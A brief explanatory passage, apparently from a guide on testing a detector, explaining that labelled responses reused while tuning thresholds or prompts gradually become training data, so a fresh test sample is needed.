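The stored labels also become less useful for testing as a team reuses them. Each time the team changes a threshold or prompt because of the test results, the detector fits those particular responses a little better. After several rounds, the labelled responses are effectively training data, and the next test needs a fresh sample.
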